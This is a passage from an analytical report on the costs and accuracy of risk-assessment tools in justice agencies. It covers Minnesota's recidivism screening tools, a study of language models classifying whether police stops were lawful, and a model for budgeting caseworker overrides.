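### Upkeep, checking and appeals

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR)* lists the state's automated tool as free and requiring no interview. An agency that adopts it avoids a licence fee, but Minnesota has had to keep maintaining it. According to Zach Hamilton Consulting's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025), the state introduced the tool in 2013 and replaced it in 2016 and again in 2025. The state also hired the consultants to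 test the latest version on the records of 102,562 people released from prison.

Checking a model's forecasts takes years as well as money. Minnesota counts new convictions within three years of release, so it cannot fully test forecasts for today's prisoners until at least three years after they leave.

An agency that buys a tool still needs to check it locally. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* tested a widely used Canadian tool on 131,899 Minnesota assessments and found that its predictions were only weak to moderate.

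People may also challenge their grades. If 5% of a caseload of 1,000 appealed and each review took two hours, appeals would take 100 hours. People can also contest an officer's grade, so appeals count against a model only if it leads to more of them or harder ones. A score that staff can explain may help, and Minnesota made the scoring in its 2025 version more transparent for staff and prisoners.

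### Lawyers and language models

Language models could reduce the cost of classifications that depend on reading. In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to stop someone. Lawyers can check whether a written report of a stop meets this standard, but in the large city that Abrams and Choi studied in *Prose and Cons*, lawyers had reviewed only about 4% of roughly a million stops. At three minutes a report, reading all the reports would take about 50,000 hours.

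Abrams and Choi trained language models on the lawyers' decisions about 41,332 stops between 2012 and 2023, holding back a tenth for testing. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, matched the lawyers' decisions on 90.1% of the test stops. Labelling every stop lawful would have matched about 80% of their decisions, because the lawyers judged 80.3% of all the stops lawful. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 identified about 70% of the stops the lawyers considered illegal. A law student the researchers had trained agreed with the lawyers on 77.0% of stops.

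These figures measure agreement with a small group of lawyers who represented people suing over police stops. If those lawyers were consistently too strict about one kind of stop, the model would learn to be too strict as well, and it would still score well because the same lawyers supplied the test answers. Lawyers for the city, who had the opposite incentive, agreed with them on 87.0% of 1,311 stops. The model agrees with the plaintiffs' lawyers slightly more often than the city's lawyers do, but this does not show that it applies the law more accurately than either group. The model also uses only the police account, so a false report could mislead both it and the lawyers.

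The model can identify many of the hard cases. The two sets of lawyers agreed on 95.6% of the stops where it was most confident, but only 65.4% of those where it was least confident. On the 85% of test stops where it was most confident, it matched the suing side's lawyers 95% of the time. A city could accept those answers and send the rest to lawyers, but for a million stops, the lawyers would still have to review about 150,000 reports, more than three times as many as they reviewed for the study.

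A smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.2, reached 87.9% agreement and can run on a single graphics processor. The low price of each new answer depends on the tens of thousands of answers lawyers had already provided. GPT-5.2, a more advanced model, received instructions but was not trained on the lawyers' decisions, and it reached only 81.5%. Newer models may do better.

### Rationing overrides

Overrides use staff time and sometimes scarce places. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues treat them as a budget that caseworkers must spread over time. They assume that limited places, managers' supervision and lack of time already cap the number of overrides, and work out how a caseworker should use those that remain. They do not propose that agencies impose a cap.

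Suppose a caseworker has k overrides left. The rule is to use one now only if its benefit is at least

(expected future benefit with k overrides) − (expected future benefit with k − 1 overrides)

In the earlier example of a caseworker with two weeks and one override, an override was useful in half of all weeks, and saving it for the second week gained 10 percentage points on average. The best choice also depends on how much the benefits vary. If every useful override gained exactly the average of 20 points, the caseworker should use it in the first week whenever it would help.

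Now suppose that four in five useful overrides gain only 5 points and the fifth gains 80. The average is still 20, and saving the override is still worth 10. The caseworker should pass over the 5-point cases and wait for an 80-point one, so the chance of using the override in the first week falls from 50% to 10%. Halving every benefit would change neither decision, because the value of waiting would halve too. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that the best rate of overriding depends on how unevenly the benefits are spread and not on their overall size.

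In St Louis, the odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were also more common in October, when the federal financial year begins. This pattern would fit caseworkers having a limited budget for overrides and using it early because the benefits are fairly even. But cases that build up over a weekend may differ from those on other days, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

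The model also assumes that caseworkers know how much each override would achieve. Probation officers' upward overrides made forecasts worse, and better timing would not correct that. Limiting overrides might reduce the damage, but most of the saving would come from less supervision, not less paperwork. At the US federal rate, a caseload of 1,000 would produce 106 overrides. If each took an hour of officers' and managers' time, they would take 106 hours in total, compared with 4,500 for Dutch-style assessments. A strict annual limit would also need an exception for decisive facts, because otherwise an officer who had used every override could not act on such a fact later in the year.
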